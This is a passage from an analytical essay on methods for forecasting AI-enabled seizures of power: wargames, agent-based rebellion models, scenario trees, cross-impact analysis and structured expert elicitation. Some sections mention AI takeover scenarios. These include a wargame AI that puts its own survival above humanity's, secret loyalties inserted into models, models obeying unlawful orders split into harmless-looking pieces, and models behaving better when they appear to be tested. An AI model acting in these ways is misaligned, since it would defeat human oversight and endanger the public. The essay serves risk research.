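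Designers have good reason to use unlikely scenarios, because players learn little from a game in which the loser concedes on the first night. The Transition Integrity Project encouraged both campaigns to play aggressively. Its organisers acknowledged that they could not tell whether the players' failure to compromise predicted real behaviour or resulted from the game's rewards for partisanship. They also suspected that recent news had influenced the players. In the game, the military refused to support Trump's team, but the players had just watched real commanders behave cautiously after the clearing of protesters from Lafayette Square.

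Weather forecasters can treat the share of simulation runs that produce an outcome as its probability because they can check and correct their forecasts against thousands of days of real weather. They run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and if it rains in 30% of the runs, they may forecast a 30% chance of rain.

In *From Theory to Simulation*, Lustick, Alcorn and colleagues built an agent-based model of Thailand and used the spread of outcomes across its runs to forecast political events from August 2010 to July 2011. A good record across many countries and years could in principle justify trusting such a model, but one year in one country is far too little to check its calibration. For AI-enabled seizures of power, there is no record to check forecasts against.

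### Games about advanced AI

*Intelligence Rising* is a game about a race to build extremely powerful AI. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) review 43 games they ran between 2020 and 2024. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. On each turn, a team picks two policy actions and divides up its AI research effort, which it can do in secret. A facilitator then works out the results of all the teams' choices together.

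Some patterns in the games are relevant to who could seize power. When the US government partnered with AI companies, the companies often kept the final decision about deploying the most advanced AI, while the state kept its military power. Theft of AI models or of the secrets behind them was among the most common events, so a forecaster who counts the people with access to the most powerful AI should allow for thieves as well as executives. No team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although facilitators offered that choice in almost every game.

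Players often objected to scenarios in which a single company became rich enough to "capture the future". Gruetzemacher and colleagues were unsure whether this showed good judgement about markets or a failure of imagination. Either way, a path that players dismiss as silly will rarely appear in their games, so its absence is little evidence that it is unlikely.

The same three people helped design the game, ran it and wrote up the lessons. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, and most of their players already knew a good deal about AI. They also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, partly to challenge players' assumptions. Real progress turned out closer to the game's pace than to their forecasts, but that doesn't make the rest of the game more accurate.

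The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, runs an exercise based on *AI 2027*, its scenario in which AI systems speed up their own development. Adler describes a session with about a dozen players in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. Each half-hour round covered a few months, and one person played the entire AI safety community. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to decide its values, which led it to put its own survival above what was right for humanity. How often AIs take over in such games depends partly on which values the designers assign to each dice roll. It also depends on how well a human player plans, and Adler points out that a real superintelligence would make better plans.

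Changing one government's attitude has reversed the outcome. The humans won easily in a session where a competent US president took the danger seriously and organised an international pause in AI development, but the AIs won easily when China took that role instead. In the second session, there was a power struggle inside an American AI company, and it mattered who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the AI's standing instructions. Forecasters could usefully check both at real companies, however unlikely the rest of the story may be. The exercise isn't independent support for *AI 2027*, because the scenario drew on earlier wargames and now sets the pace of the new ones.

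The think tank RAND has run related games for people who advise governments. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four runs of a "robot insurgency" scenario, and a second *Infinite Potential* report (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six runs of one called "Two Moonshots". In both scenarios, players act as senior officials and recommend what the US government should do. Such games are poorly suited to studying a self-coup because the players' job is to help the president.

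Nobody appears to have published a wargame about an AI-enabled seizure of power inside a democracy. The nearest thing is probably a written scenario, the AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. Members of the team guessed that the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator was between 2% and 20%, assuming that AI itself does not take over. They did not get these numbers by counting outcomes across simulation runs.

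### Epstein's model of rebellion

Many simulations of unrest build on the model in Epstein's *Modeling civil violence* (2002). In the model, citizens and police move around a grid. Each citizen decides whether to rebel by weighing a grievance against the risk of arrest.

A citizen's grievance is

$$G = H(1-L)$$

where $H$ is personal hardship and $L$ is the government's legitimacy, both between 0 and 1. Hardship differs from person to person, while everyone sees the same legitimacy. If $L$ is 1, even people in great hardship have no grievance.

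The citizen then looks around and counts the police, $C$, and the active rebels, $A$, including themselves. The estimated chance of arrest is

$$P = 1-e^{-kC/A}$$

Epstein set $k$ to 2.3, so that a lone rebel facing one police officer expects a 90% chance of arrest. That chance falls as others join. Citizens also differ in how much they dislike risk, $R$, and each one rebels if

$$G - RP > T$$

where $T$ is a small threshold, usually 0.1.

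A citizen with $H=0.9$ and $R=0.5$ under a government with $L=0.82$ has a grievance of 0.162. Alone with one officer in sight, the citizen has a net risk $RP$ of 0.45 and stays quiet. Once 17 others are rebelling nearby, the risk drops to 0.06 and the citizen joins them. The simulation therefore produces long calm periods broken by sudden outbursts, which start when angry people happen to gather where there are few police.

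Epstein also found that a sudden, moderate fall in legitimacy produced a bigger outburst than a much larger fall spread over many small steps. If that holds for real populations, a president who takes over gradually should expect less resistance than one who does it all at once.

Automating the security forces would change several of the model's inputs. The directions here are reasoned guesses:

| Input | Probable change with automated forces |
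|---|---|
| Number of police, $C$ | Rises if machines are cheaper than officers |
| Distance police can see | Rises with drones and cameras |
| Arrest constant, $k$ | Rises if machines identify people reliably |
| Distance citizens can see | Falls if the government cuts communications |
| Legitimacy, $L$ | Could fall if people resent machines policing them |

With three officers or machines in sight instead of one, the citizen in the example would wait for 52 others instead of 17.

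The most important assumption in Epstein's model for this purpose is that the police never defect, so they already behave like obedient machines. Epstein cites the Petrograd crowds of February 1917 as a chance gathering that turned into a revolution, but much of the city's garrison joined them. Simply adding more police to the model would miss the main effect of automation. It would be better to let human police defect first, check that the results look like real uprisings, and then replace some of the police with machines that can't defect.

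Epstein's model has no political order to overthrow, and Epstein did not try to measure hardship or legitimacy. The model may help estimate whether protesters could dislodge a new ruler within 30 days, but not whether anyone would seize power in the first place. Later versions add some of what is missing. *Understanding the Dynamics of Violent Political Revolutions in an Agent-Based Framework* includes organised revolutionaries who fight the police, and *A dynamic model of nonviolent resistance strategy* multiplies each person's grievance by a measure of peer pressure. The NetLogo software library includes a version of Epstein's model that anyone can run and alter.

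Simulations of coups themselves are scarcer. Sociologists published one in 1999 and tested it on Thailand from 1932 to 1992, a period with enough coups to make a test possible. The global game from Baker and colleagues is a different kind of model, but it is at least fitted to data from real coups.

### Language models as players

Wargames with human players are slow and expensive. The 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* took almost 200 hours, while a language model can play a whole game in minutes and then play another.

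*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which language models played eight fictional countries. In any one game, the same model played all eight. Each turn, the models chose from a fixed list of actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated at times, in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Those models are long out of date, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

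*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compares how language models and national security experts responded to the same fictional US–China crisis. Their choices broadly agreed but differed in many details. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the models' choices. That would be a serious fault in a game about coups, where the outcome can depend on one officer's stubbornness.

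In more recent exercises, people have played against an AI opponent. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) tested whether an AI could pursue consistent aims over several turns of an Arctic crisis and behave in ways experts would find realistic. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, members of two US House committees played the US government against an agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 past cyber operations.

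Realism of this kind is a good standard for training officials. It is less useful for forecasting something that has never happened, because experts most readily recognise behaviour as realistic when they already expect it. An agent trained on past operations has the same weakness as a regression on past coups, since the data for both include no general who could act without soldiers.

A language model may be the best available player for the role of the AI systems themselves. If a ministry plans to rely on a particular model, researchers can put that model in the game and see whether it follows an unlawful order. The result may not hold for the next version, and a model may behave better in what looks like a test than it would in actual use. The result would still be better evidence than a person's guess about what the AI would do.

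### What games can add to a forecast

Games are best at finding gaps. The report on the 2020 games warned, five months before the Capitol riot, that federal law gave Congress little guidance on resolving disputed electoral votes. Congress tightened the law in 2022 and made clear that the vice president has no power to decide such disputes. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes a comparable gap. Participants had to decide when attacks using a fictional AI model became a national crisis, and whether to act against the model's developer, which the state had publicly backed. A government facing an attempted takeover by its favoured AI company would have to make the same two decisions in less time.

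Wargames can change a forecast by exposing gaps in safeguards, but not through a count of runs. For example, if a game shows that one official could switch every military AI system to a new commander, the forecaster can check whether this is true of real systems. If it is, the forecaster should lower the estimate of how many people a plot needs.

Repeated runs help most when the organisers change one assumption at a time. Suppose they play 20 games about a president who tries to stay in power illegally. In ten games, the security forces' machines obey the president alone, and the takeover succeeds eight times. In the other ten, a second official must approve each order, and it succeeds three times. These success rates don't estimate the probability of a takeover in any real country. The gap between them is some evidence that the second approval matters, though chance alone would produce a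 gap at least this big about 7% of the time.

Organisers would also need to assign players to the two versions at random and, ideally, use several facilitators. Otherwise, a facilitator who believes in the safeguard could unintentionally create the gap.

Written scenarios can follow the same principle, though it is hard to follow strictly. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* changes two main assumptions of *AI 2027* and keeps its timeline. But it also makes alignment slightly easier, the US government more competent and AI persuasion more important, so readers can't be sure which change altered the ending.

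Agent-based models make this much easier, because a computer can run every combination of assumptions thousands of times. Forecasters learn something useful if a takeover succeeds under nearly all plausible settings once machines make up half the forces. But if the result changes when the arrest constant drops from 2.3 to 2.0, they mainly learn that the constant needs to be measured.

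## Weighting scenarios and linking their probabilities

A wargame can suggest how a president with loyal machines might defeat Congress, but a forecaster also needs to know how likely a president is to have them. Forecasters usually split the future into scenarios and weight the chance of a seizure of power in each by that scenario's probability. The developments that make up a scenario often make one another more or less likely, so a forecaster who treats them as independent can be wrong by a wide margin.

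### How Davidson arrived at 10%

In August 2025 the host of the AXRP podcast asked Tom Davidson how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States. Davidson said 10%, called the number "very made up", and gave roughly the same probability to a takeover by AI itself.

Asked for reasons, Davidson began with developments that seemed fairly likely: only a few companies would build superintelligent AI, the government could gain a lot of control over it, and company leaders would use it to increase their own influence at least a little. Other steps seemed less likely. An executive would have to do something egregious, such as building a secret loyalty into the AI, before anyone introduced checks that made this hard, and the plan would then have to work. Davidson suggested there might be two such steps, each with a 40% chance.

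Two steps of 40% multiply to 16%, not 10%. The numbers agree if the "fairly likely" developments have a combined probability of about 63%, since $0.63 \times 0.16 \approx 0.10$. That is a reasonable reading, though Davidson was speaking off the cuff and didn't state this probability.

The multiplication also requires the second 40% to be the chance that the plan works *if someone tries it*. This could be well above the chance that such a plan would work in general, because people are more likely to try when they expect to succeed. The two steps may have a common cause as well. Suppose oversight of AI companies is equally likely to turn out weak or strong, and each step has a 70% chance under weak oversight and a 10% chance under strong oversight. Each step then has a 40% chance on average, but the chance of both is

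$$\frac{0.7^2+0.1^2}{2} = 0.25$$

or 25% instead of 16%.

Davidson's two steps mostly describe a plot by a company executive. Davidson noticed this while answering, and wondered whether to add the route through the head of state. If the two routes have probabilities $p_C$ and $p_G$, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$p_C + p_G - p_{\text{both}}$$

If each route has a 10% probability, the total must lie between 10% and 20%, and it is 19% if the routes are independent. Adding the two probabilities is therefore nearly right unless the routes largely coincide. For example, a president and an executive could seize power together, which a forecaster should count only once.

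Even with both routes included, the estimate leaves out others. Elsewhere in the interview, Davidson says that military staff who buy and set up AI systems might be able to choose whom the systems obey, and that employees who do the final training of a company's models would be well placed to insert a secret loyalty. A foreign government could also tamper with the models. These routes are probably less likely than the main two, but Davidson gave no number for any of them.

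The 10% also has no time window. Davidson gave one in another interview, for the Future of Life Institute, which Cognitive Revolution reposted in *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. He put the probability for the United States at about 10% over 30 years, compared with about 2% if existing political trends continued without AI. It is unclear whether the 10% includes the 2%. If it does, seizures that depend on AI account for only about eight percentage points.

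When the interviewer asked about the next five years, Davidson called the question tough and gave no number. Davidson expects the risk to rise as AI becomes powerful, then fall if governments deploy AI systems that protect the balance of power, and thinks the danger will probably appear and be resolved within about four years. On that view, the five-year forecast depends mostly on when those four years fall. If there is a 25% chance that they fall within the next five years, the forecast is 2.5%, and if the chance is 60%, it is 6%. Spreading the 10% evenly over the 30 years, which ignores this timing, gives 0.35% a year and 1.7% over five years.

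### A tree with two conditions

A scenario tree makes such assumptions easier to see. Each branching point splits into outcomes that are mutually exclusive and include every possibility. This example covers one country through the end of 2036, and all its numbers are invented. There is a 30% chance that one AI project gets far ahead of the others and a 40% chance that automated forces become widespread. A seizure of power has a 20% chance if both happen, 3% if only one does, and 0.2% if neither does.

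If the two conditions are independent, the chance of both is $0.3 \times 0.4$, or 12%, and the forecast comes to 3.9%. But they may well be linked, since a project that is far ahead could supply the software that armed forces need. Suppose such a project raises the chance of widespread automation to 70%, while the overall chance stays at 40%. The forecast then rises to 5.1%:

| Scenario | Chance of a seizure | Probability if independent | Contribution | Probability if linked | Contribution |
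|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions | 20% | 12% | 2.40% | 21% | 4.20% |
| Only a far-ahead project | 3% | 18% | 0.54% | 9% | 0.27% |
| Only automated forces | 3% | 28% | 0.84% | 19% | 0.57% |
| Neither | 0.2% | 42% | 0.08% | 51% | 0.10% |
| Total | | 100% | 3.9% | 100% | 5.1% |

The chance of automation *without* a far-ahead project has to fall to 27% to keep the overall chance at 40%. A forecaster who forgets to lower it from 40% would raise the overall chance to 49% and the forecast to 5.4%. Those figures would be correct if the 40% had always meant the chance without such a project, so forecasters should say whether they mean that or the overall chance.

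The link between the conditions can move the forecast only between 2.2%, if they never occurred together, and 6.4%, if a far-ahead project always brought automated forces with it. The 20% figure matters more. Halving it lowers the linked forecast to 3.0%, and doubling it raises the forecast to 9.3%, because about four fifths of the total risk comes from the scenario with both conditions. A forecaster with limited time should therefore work on the 20% figure first, perhaps with the help of the veto-player model.

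The tree also doesn't show when the conditions are met. If both are first met in 2035, plotters have less than two years to act before the window closes, but if both are met in 2028, they have eight or nine. The 20% therefore has to be an average over the possible dates, and a forecaster who expects late automation should lower it.

### Cross-impact analysis

A forecaster can link two conditions by hand, but keeping track of ten is much harder. Cross-impact analysis records how each event in a set changes the probability of the others. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed it in 1966 and used it in a promotional game for an aluminium company. Each card described a future event and its probability. Players rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see which other events had become more or less likely. Gordon and Hayward turned the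 procedure into a computer program in 1968.

In *Cross-Impact Method*, Gordon (1994) explains how to link the probabilities of events using expert judgements. The experts choose the events, usually between 10 and 40, and give each an initial probability. Then, for every pair, they estimate what the probability of one event would become if the other happened.

The next step is to check these answers against the initial probabilities. Suppose event $A$ has a 50% chance and event $B$ a 60% chance. In 100 imagined futures, $A$ happens in 50 and $B$ in 60, so at least 10 futures must contain both. An expert therefore can't say that $B$ rules out $A$. In general,

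$$\frac{P(A)+P(B)-1}{P(B)} \leq P(A \mid B) \leq \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

which here allows anything from 17% to 83%. If an answer falls outside the limits, the experts have to change either that answer or an initial probability. Gordon considers what they learn by doing this one of the method's main benefits.

Answers can satisfy these limits and still contradict each other, as happens in one of Gordon's own illustrations. Event 1 has a 25% chance and event 2 a 40% chance. If event 2 happens, event 1 rises to 60%, which implies that both happen in 24% of futures. If event 1 happens, event 2 rises to 50%, which implies that both happen in only 12.5%. These can't all be right if the initial probabilities already take the other events into account. A forecaster should therefore also check that

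$$P(A \mid B)\,P(B) = P(B \mid A)\,P(A)$$

In the tree, the chance of both conditions is 21%. The tree's numbers also imply that, if automated forces are widespread, there is a 52.5% chance that one project is far ahead. If that seems too high, the tree's 70% figure is probably too high as well.

Once the answers are consistent, the program picks an event at random and uses a random number to decide whether it happens. It then adjusts the odds, $p/(1-p)$, of the other events. A far-ahead project raises the chance of automation from 40% to 70%, which raises the odds from 0.67 to 2.33, so the program multiplies the odds of automation by 3.5 whenever such a project appears. A run is complete when the program has decided every event. After thousands of runs, the share in which an event happened is its new probability. Counting runs makes sense here, though it didn't in the wargames, because every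 run draws on probabilities that somebody has stated and others can dispute.

Considering events only in pairs can produce large errors when two conditions matter jointly. In the tree, either condition alone raises the chance of a seizure from 0.2% to 3%, which multiplies the odds by about 15. Multiplying the odds by 15 again gives a 32% chance when both conditions hold, instead of the 20% the forecaster intended, and the linked forecast becomes 7.7% instead of 5.1%. Gordon acknowledges that important interactions may involve three or more events, but says that asking about them would greatly increase the work.

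A Bayesian network avoids this problem. Its builders specify the probability of each event under every combination of the events that directly influence it. The tree is already a small Bayesian network, with one probability for the far-ahead project, two for automation and four for the seizure of power. Probabilities specified this way are always consistent with one another, but each additional yes-or-no influence on an event doubles the number needed for that event. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends these networks for AI-enabled cyberattacks, partly because users can vary one probability at a time to see which ones affect the result most.

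Neither method alone shows whether one event causes another. In the tree, a forecaster who *learns* that no project is far ahead should lower the forecast to 1.0%, partly because automated forces are then also less likely. If a government *prevents* any project from getting far ahead, but the threat of war keeps the chance of automation at 40%, the risk falls only to 1.3%. The difference is small here, but it could be large if the threat of war caused most of the risk.

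Cross-impact analysis also takes a lot of work. Ten events require 90 conditional judgements and 40 events require 1,560, and Gordon warns that people are likely to tire before they finish. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, recommend the method for important decisions but found no empirical studies of its accuracy. They also warn that the simulations tend to focus on the most likely scenarios and may neglect extreme ones. A seizure of power with a 1% chance could disappear from a summary of the runs, so a forecaster should separately examine the runs in which one occurs.

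### Influence scores instead of probabilities

Many experts will say that weak oversight would encourage military automation, but not that it would raise the probability from 27% to 41%. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) describes a version of the method for such experts. They score each influence from −3 (strongly hindering) to +3 (strongly promoting). A scenario picks one state for every factor, and the analyst adds up the scenario's influences on each factor's possible states. The scenario is consistent if no factor has another state with a higher total than the one picked.

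Weimer-Jehle illustrates this with an example of five people who influence one another's opinions. Each can agree with a statement, disagree or be indifferent, which makes 243 combinations. Only two are consistent, one in which everyone is indifferent and one in which two particular people agree and the other three disagree.

Here is a smaller example with invented scores, about the AI race, oversight and the armed forces. Each score shows how strongly the row promotes the state named in the column, and the opposite state gets the same score with the sign reversed:

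| If this is the case | One project far ahead | Forces automated | Oversight weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project is far ahead | – | +2 | +1 |
| Several projects are close together | – | −1 | −1 |
| Oversight is weak | +1 | +2 | – |
| Oversight is strong | −1 | −2 | – |

The state of the forces does not influence the other two factors. The scenario with a far-ahead project, automated forces and strong oversight is inconsistent because strong oversight favours a closer race, while a far-ahead project favours weak oversight. Only two of the eight possible combinations are consistent. In one, a project is far ahead, oversight is weak and the forces are automated. In the other, all three are reversed.

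This suggests that the dangerous conditions may arrive together, so a forecaster shouldn't multiply their probabilities as if they were independent. But it doesn't give the probability of either combination. The inconsistent combinations could also happen, since governments sometimes regulate a dominant company strictly, and real countries can spend years in an unstable position.

Weimer-Jehle shows why we can't get probabilities by starting from every combination, repeatedly changing the inconsistent states, and counting how many starting points lead to each consistent scenario. Different rules for making the changes lead to the same consistent scenarios but can give them different shares of the starting points, and there is no way to tell from the experts' scores which rule is right.

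Researchers have extended the method to changes over time. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) used a panel of AI-simulated experts to provide the scores for energy scenarios, then added random shocks to produce pathways from 2025 to 2050. Simulated experts make the scoring much less tedious, but if they all run on the same model, they may share its errors. Twenty copies of one model would be poor veto players for the same reason.

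### Scenario studies of AI

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, built one of the largest sets of AI scenarios. They used general morphological analysis, which lists the possible states of each factor and removes contradictory combinations, although Koessler and Schuett describe the study as cross-impact analysis. Its 14 factors, which include the speed of AI progress, who develops the technology and how well governments control it, allow about 15 million combinations. The researchers collected 79 surveys on how likely each state was and 42 on how much impact it would have, then grouped the results into broad futures. In one, power moves from nation states to leading AI companies.

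A forecaster can't use the likelihood ratings as probabilities in a tree, because they add up to more than 100%. For how widely advanced AI would spread, respondents gave 66% to a few centres of power, 49% to wide distribution and 38% to centralisation, a total of 153%. The three ratings for when advanced AI would arrive add up to 151%. These totals aren't mistakes by the respondents, because Kilian and colleagues had told them to judge each state independently and presented the survey as a ranking exercise, not a prediction. Dividing by 1.53 would reduce the rating for centralisation to 25%, but that would be a probability only if the ratings were proportional to probabilities, and there is no reason to think they were.

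The study also reports correlations between the ratings, some above 0.99. These show which ratings tended to be high or low together, but respondents who rated everything high would produce such correlations even if they thought the events were unrelated. Estimating a conditional probability would require asking respondents directly, for example, how likely an arms race is if one company is far ahead.

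More recent scenarios have similar limits. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a set that the British government developed in 2023. The original team took five uncertainties with two extremes each, which made 32 combinations, and removed implausible ones, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five most diverse and informative. This method suits policy testing, but it left out eight plausible combinations and did not select for likelihood. The office notes that the five scenarios overlap, that the future could move from one to another, and that it did not try to estimate their likelihood. Giving them weights that add up to 100% would therefore be a mistake. CFG, a Brussels think tank, has published five more scenarios, including one in which companies consolidate power.

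Other work describes the steps to a disaster without quantifying them. Ze Shen Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps pathways for six kinds of risk, though coups are not among them. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), researchers often build scenarios and estimate probabilities separately. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes a little closer to combining the two. It surveyed 272 experts, who placed the centralisation of power among the most severe risks and estimated severity both with and without cost-effective safeguards. A forecaster of AI-enabled seizures of power could borrow that design and ask every question twice, first assuming strict rules on military AI and then assuming no such rules.

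For now, forecasters can best use published scenarios by borrowing the uncertainties they identify rather than their storylines. For example, the British set includes the question of how concentrated the most advanced AI development will be. A forecaster could turn this into a yes-or-no question with a date, make it a branch of the tree, and estimate its probability separately.

### Errors in splitting a forecast

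Multiplying the probabilities of too many steps can make almost any scenario look unlikely. Suppose a forecaster splits each of Davidson's two 40% steps into three smaller ones. Each smaller step needs a probability of about 74% to leave the result unchanged. If the forecaster instead gives each one 60%, which may sound reasonable, the chance of completing all six is under 5% instead of 16%, even though the scenario is the same. People are often reluctant to write 95%, and they forget that a plotter who has already overcome five obstacles is probably good at overcoming them. A plotter who is blocked at one step may also find another way round.

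It helps to use only a few steps and to state at each one what has already happened. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) gives an example with three: the capability exists, someone misuses it if it exists, and harm follows if they do. Before estimating the steps, the forecaster should write down a direct estimate of the whole event. If that estimate and the product of the steps differ by a factor of three, one of the steps is probably wrong, or the chain has left out another route.

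Long lists of alternative routes cause the opposite error. A forecaster who thinks of 20 ways to seize power, and gives each 2% because anything lower feels overconfident, gets a total of 33% if the routes are independent. Estimating the total for a group of routes before dividing it among them makes this error less likely.

Overlaps and gaps are easier to fix. The tree has neither, because each of the tree's questions has exactly one answer in every possible future. For a list of routes, the forecaster needs a rule for joint plots, such as assigning each one to whoever controls the government after 30 days. The forecast should also include a branch for routes that nobody has thought of, because leaving it out amounts to guessing that their probability is zero. If the named scenarios cover 85% of possible futures, and the forecaster guesses that the remaining 15% have a 5% chance of a seizure,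 that branch adds 0.75 percentage points to the total.

Vivid stories tend to get too much weight. "An AI executive seizes power" must be at least as likely as "an AI executive seizes power during a crisis over Taiwan, using a secret loyalty in the army's drones", but the longer version can feel more plausible because it is easier to picture. Kilian and colleagues mention a related bias, the availability heuristic, which leads people to think recent events are more likely to happen again. Someone who has just spent a day in a wargame about a coup is probably a poor judge of how likely one is. Before assigning weights, a forecaster should reduce each story to the conditions it needs and write equally detailed stories in which the plot fails, for example because an auditor finds the secret loyalty or the drones ignore the order.

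The hardest error to detect is choosing weights that merely restate what the author already believed. In the AXRP interview, Davidson gave the 10% estimate first and the two steps afterwards, so the steps explain it but aren't independent evidence for it. The steps were still useful, because going through them led Davidson to think the number should perhaps be higher.

In a LessWrong discussion, *scenario planning for ai x risk*, one participant argues that scenarios built from expert forecasts are only as predictive as those forecasts. Another replies that the scenarios could be more accurate when experts disagree about the starting point but agree on what would follow. For instance, forecasters might disagree widely about when armies will automate but largely agree about how dangerous automated forces would be under one person's control. In that case it makes sense to ask about the date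 and the danger separately, and to update the estimated date as procurement records come in.

A forecaster can avoid restating a prior by recording every input and its evidence before calculating the total. Having someone else provide some of the inputs also helps. If a forecaster who expected 2% gets 5.1% from the tree and then lowers the inputs until they give 2% again, the exercise has added nothing. It would be better to keep both numbers and find out which input causes the difference.

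## Asking experts in a structured way

Other people can supply inputs that the forecaster hasn't adjusted to fit a preferred conclusion, but their answers depend a good deal on how the forecaster asks. Davidson's 10% on AXRP was one person's off-the-cuff reply to an interviewer. Structured elicitation instead uses a fixed procedure to collect, test and combine experts' probability judgements. The best-known versions are Delphi, the IDEA protocol and Cooke's classical model.

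### Delphi

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method at RAND in the early 1950s to gather a committee's knowledge without the influence of its loudest members. A coordinator sends every expert the same questions, and the experts answer separately, with reasons. The coordinator then circulates an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and everyone answers again. This continues for a set number of rounds or until the answers stop changing. The forecast is usually the median of the last round.

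In an early application, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and their final answers from 167 to 360. The estimates were never tested against a real attack, so the exercise showed only that the experts' answers converged. People may move towards the middle because they have learned something or because they dislike being the outlier.

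Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed studies in which researchers could check the answers. Delphi did better than a simple average of separate judgements in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. It did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. Many of these studies used students, and many of the questions had answers one could look up in an almanac. The results are therefore decent evidence that Delphi corrects careless mistakes, but much weaker evidence that it helps people judge events with no precedent.

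Anonymity may be especially valuable here, because an employee of an AI company might not want to say in front of colleagues that their chief executive could plausibly seize power.

### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Each expert first researches the question alone and writes down the lowest plausible probability, the highest, and a best guess, in that order, so that they consider both extremes before settling on a number. A facilitator then shows the group everyone's answers under code names. The experts discuss why their answers differ, and each makes a second estimate in private. The facilitator averages the second estimates, so the experts don't have to reach a consensus.

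In 2018, Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol by having people predict 14 future measurements of the Great Barrier Reef. They randomly assigned 76 people with varying expertise to eight groups. The group averages nearly always beat individuals' estimates, and the second round improved both. Part of the improvement came from clearing up ambiguous wording, which would matter at least as much in forecasting a seizure of power. Two experts who say 1% and 10% may disagree only about whether a president who ignores a court has seized power.

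The reef is a favorable test, though. Scientists measure it regularly, so participants could look up past values and use them in discussion, and the outcomes were known within months.

### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and IDEA normally give every expert the same weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, proposed weighting experts by how well they answer test questions whose answers the organisers can check but the experts can't look up.

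For each of ten or more test questions, an expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These three numbers mark out four ranges, and for a well-calibrated expert the true answer should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Let $p_i$ be those expected shares and $s_i$ the actual shares over $N$ questions. The mismatch is

$$I = \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln \frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

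and the calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. The analyst finds it by comparing $2NI$ with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose two experts each answer 20 test questions. For the first, the true answers fall into the four ranges 3, 7, 8 and 2 times, close to the ideal of 1, 9, 9 and 1, which gives a calibration score of 0.27. For the second, they fall 5, 5, 5 and 5 times, so ranges that should have contained 90% of the answers contained half of them, and the score is 0.00014. An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by a measure of how narrow their ranges are, and anyone below a cutoff gets zero. If the two experts gave equally narrow ranges, the first would get nearly 2,000 times the weight of the second. In practice, one or two people on a panel often get all the weight.

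In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke tested whether weighting experts by performance improves the combined forecast. They set the weights using some test questions and scored the forecast on the others. These weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Robert Clemen's earlier check, on an older set of studies, found a much less clear advantage. The studies mostly concern subjects like engineering safety, disease and natural hazards, where the organisers can write test questions that closely resemble the question they care about.

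### The missing test questions

Questions that test experts' knowledge of ordinary coups are easy to write. They could ask how many African countries had a coup attempt in the 1990s, or what share of failed attempts began among junior officers. Questions about AI could ask what the best score on a particular benchmark will be next June. Neither set tests whether someone understands what happens when parliament defies a president who has machines that obey him.

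*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* found that specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to borders. Those two topics are more alike than a coup in Niger and a hidden loyalty in a company's software, so expertise in past coups may not improve forecasts of AI-enabled ones.

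Yes-or-no test questions also do little to separate good forecasters from bad ones when the probabilities are tiny. If a panel forecasts 50 independent events, each with a true chance of 1%, there is a 61% chance that none will happen. If the true chance is 0.1%, the figure is 95%. An expert who always says 1% and one who always says 0.1% will therefore usually get nearly identical scores.

Relevant knowledge is split between coup scholars and AI researchers. Coup scholars know why garrisons stay in their barracks and how often plots leak. AI researchers know more about what AI systems will be able to do, and some know who can change a model's instructions at their company. If an organiser asks both groups for a single overall estimate, each has to guess the part it doesn't know.

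Suppose AI researchers see a 60% chance that AI will be able to replace the people a plotter needs, and a 20% chance of a seizure of power if it can, for an overall forecast of 12%. Coup scholars put the same two chances at 5% and 1%, for an overall forecast of 0.05%. The average of the two overall forecasts is about 6%. But if the organiser combines the AI researchers' capability forecast with the coup scholars' political forecast, the result is 0.6%, a tenth as much.

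I think splitting the question is clearly better than averaging overall numbers, but 0.6% may still be wrong. A coup scholar who hears "AI can replace soldiers" may picture a chatbot and a few drones, and the 1% would then be an estimate for different systems from the ones the AI researchers assumed. So the organiser should have the AI researchers describe those systems in detail, let the scholars question them, and then collect second estimates, as in IDEA.

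A few test questions could cover both halves. Before an experiment like Srinivasan and colleagues' work on AI teams, experts could predict how often a given model will carry out an unlawful order split into harmless-looking pieces. Their predictions could be checked within weeks. Predicting this well is still far from forecasting a coup, but it is closer than answering questions about the 1990s.

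### Crowds on African coups

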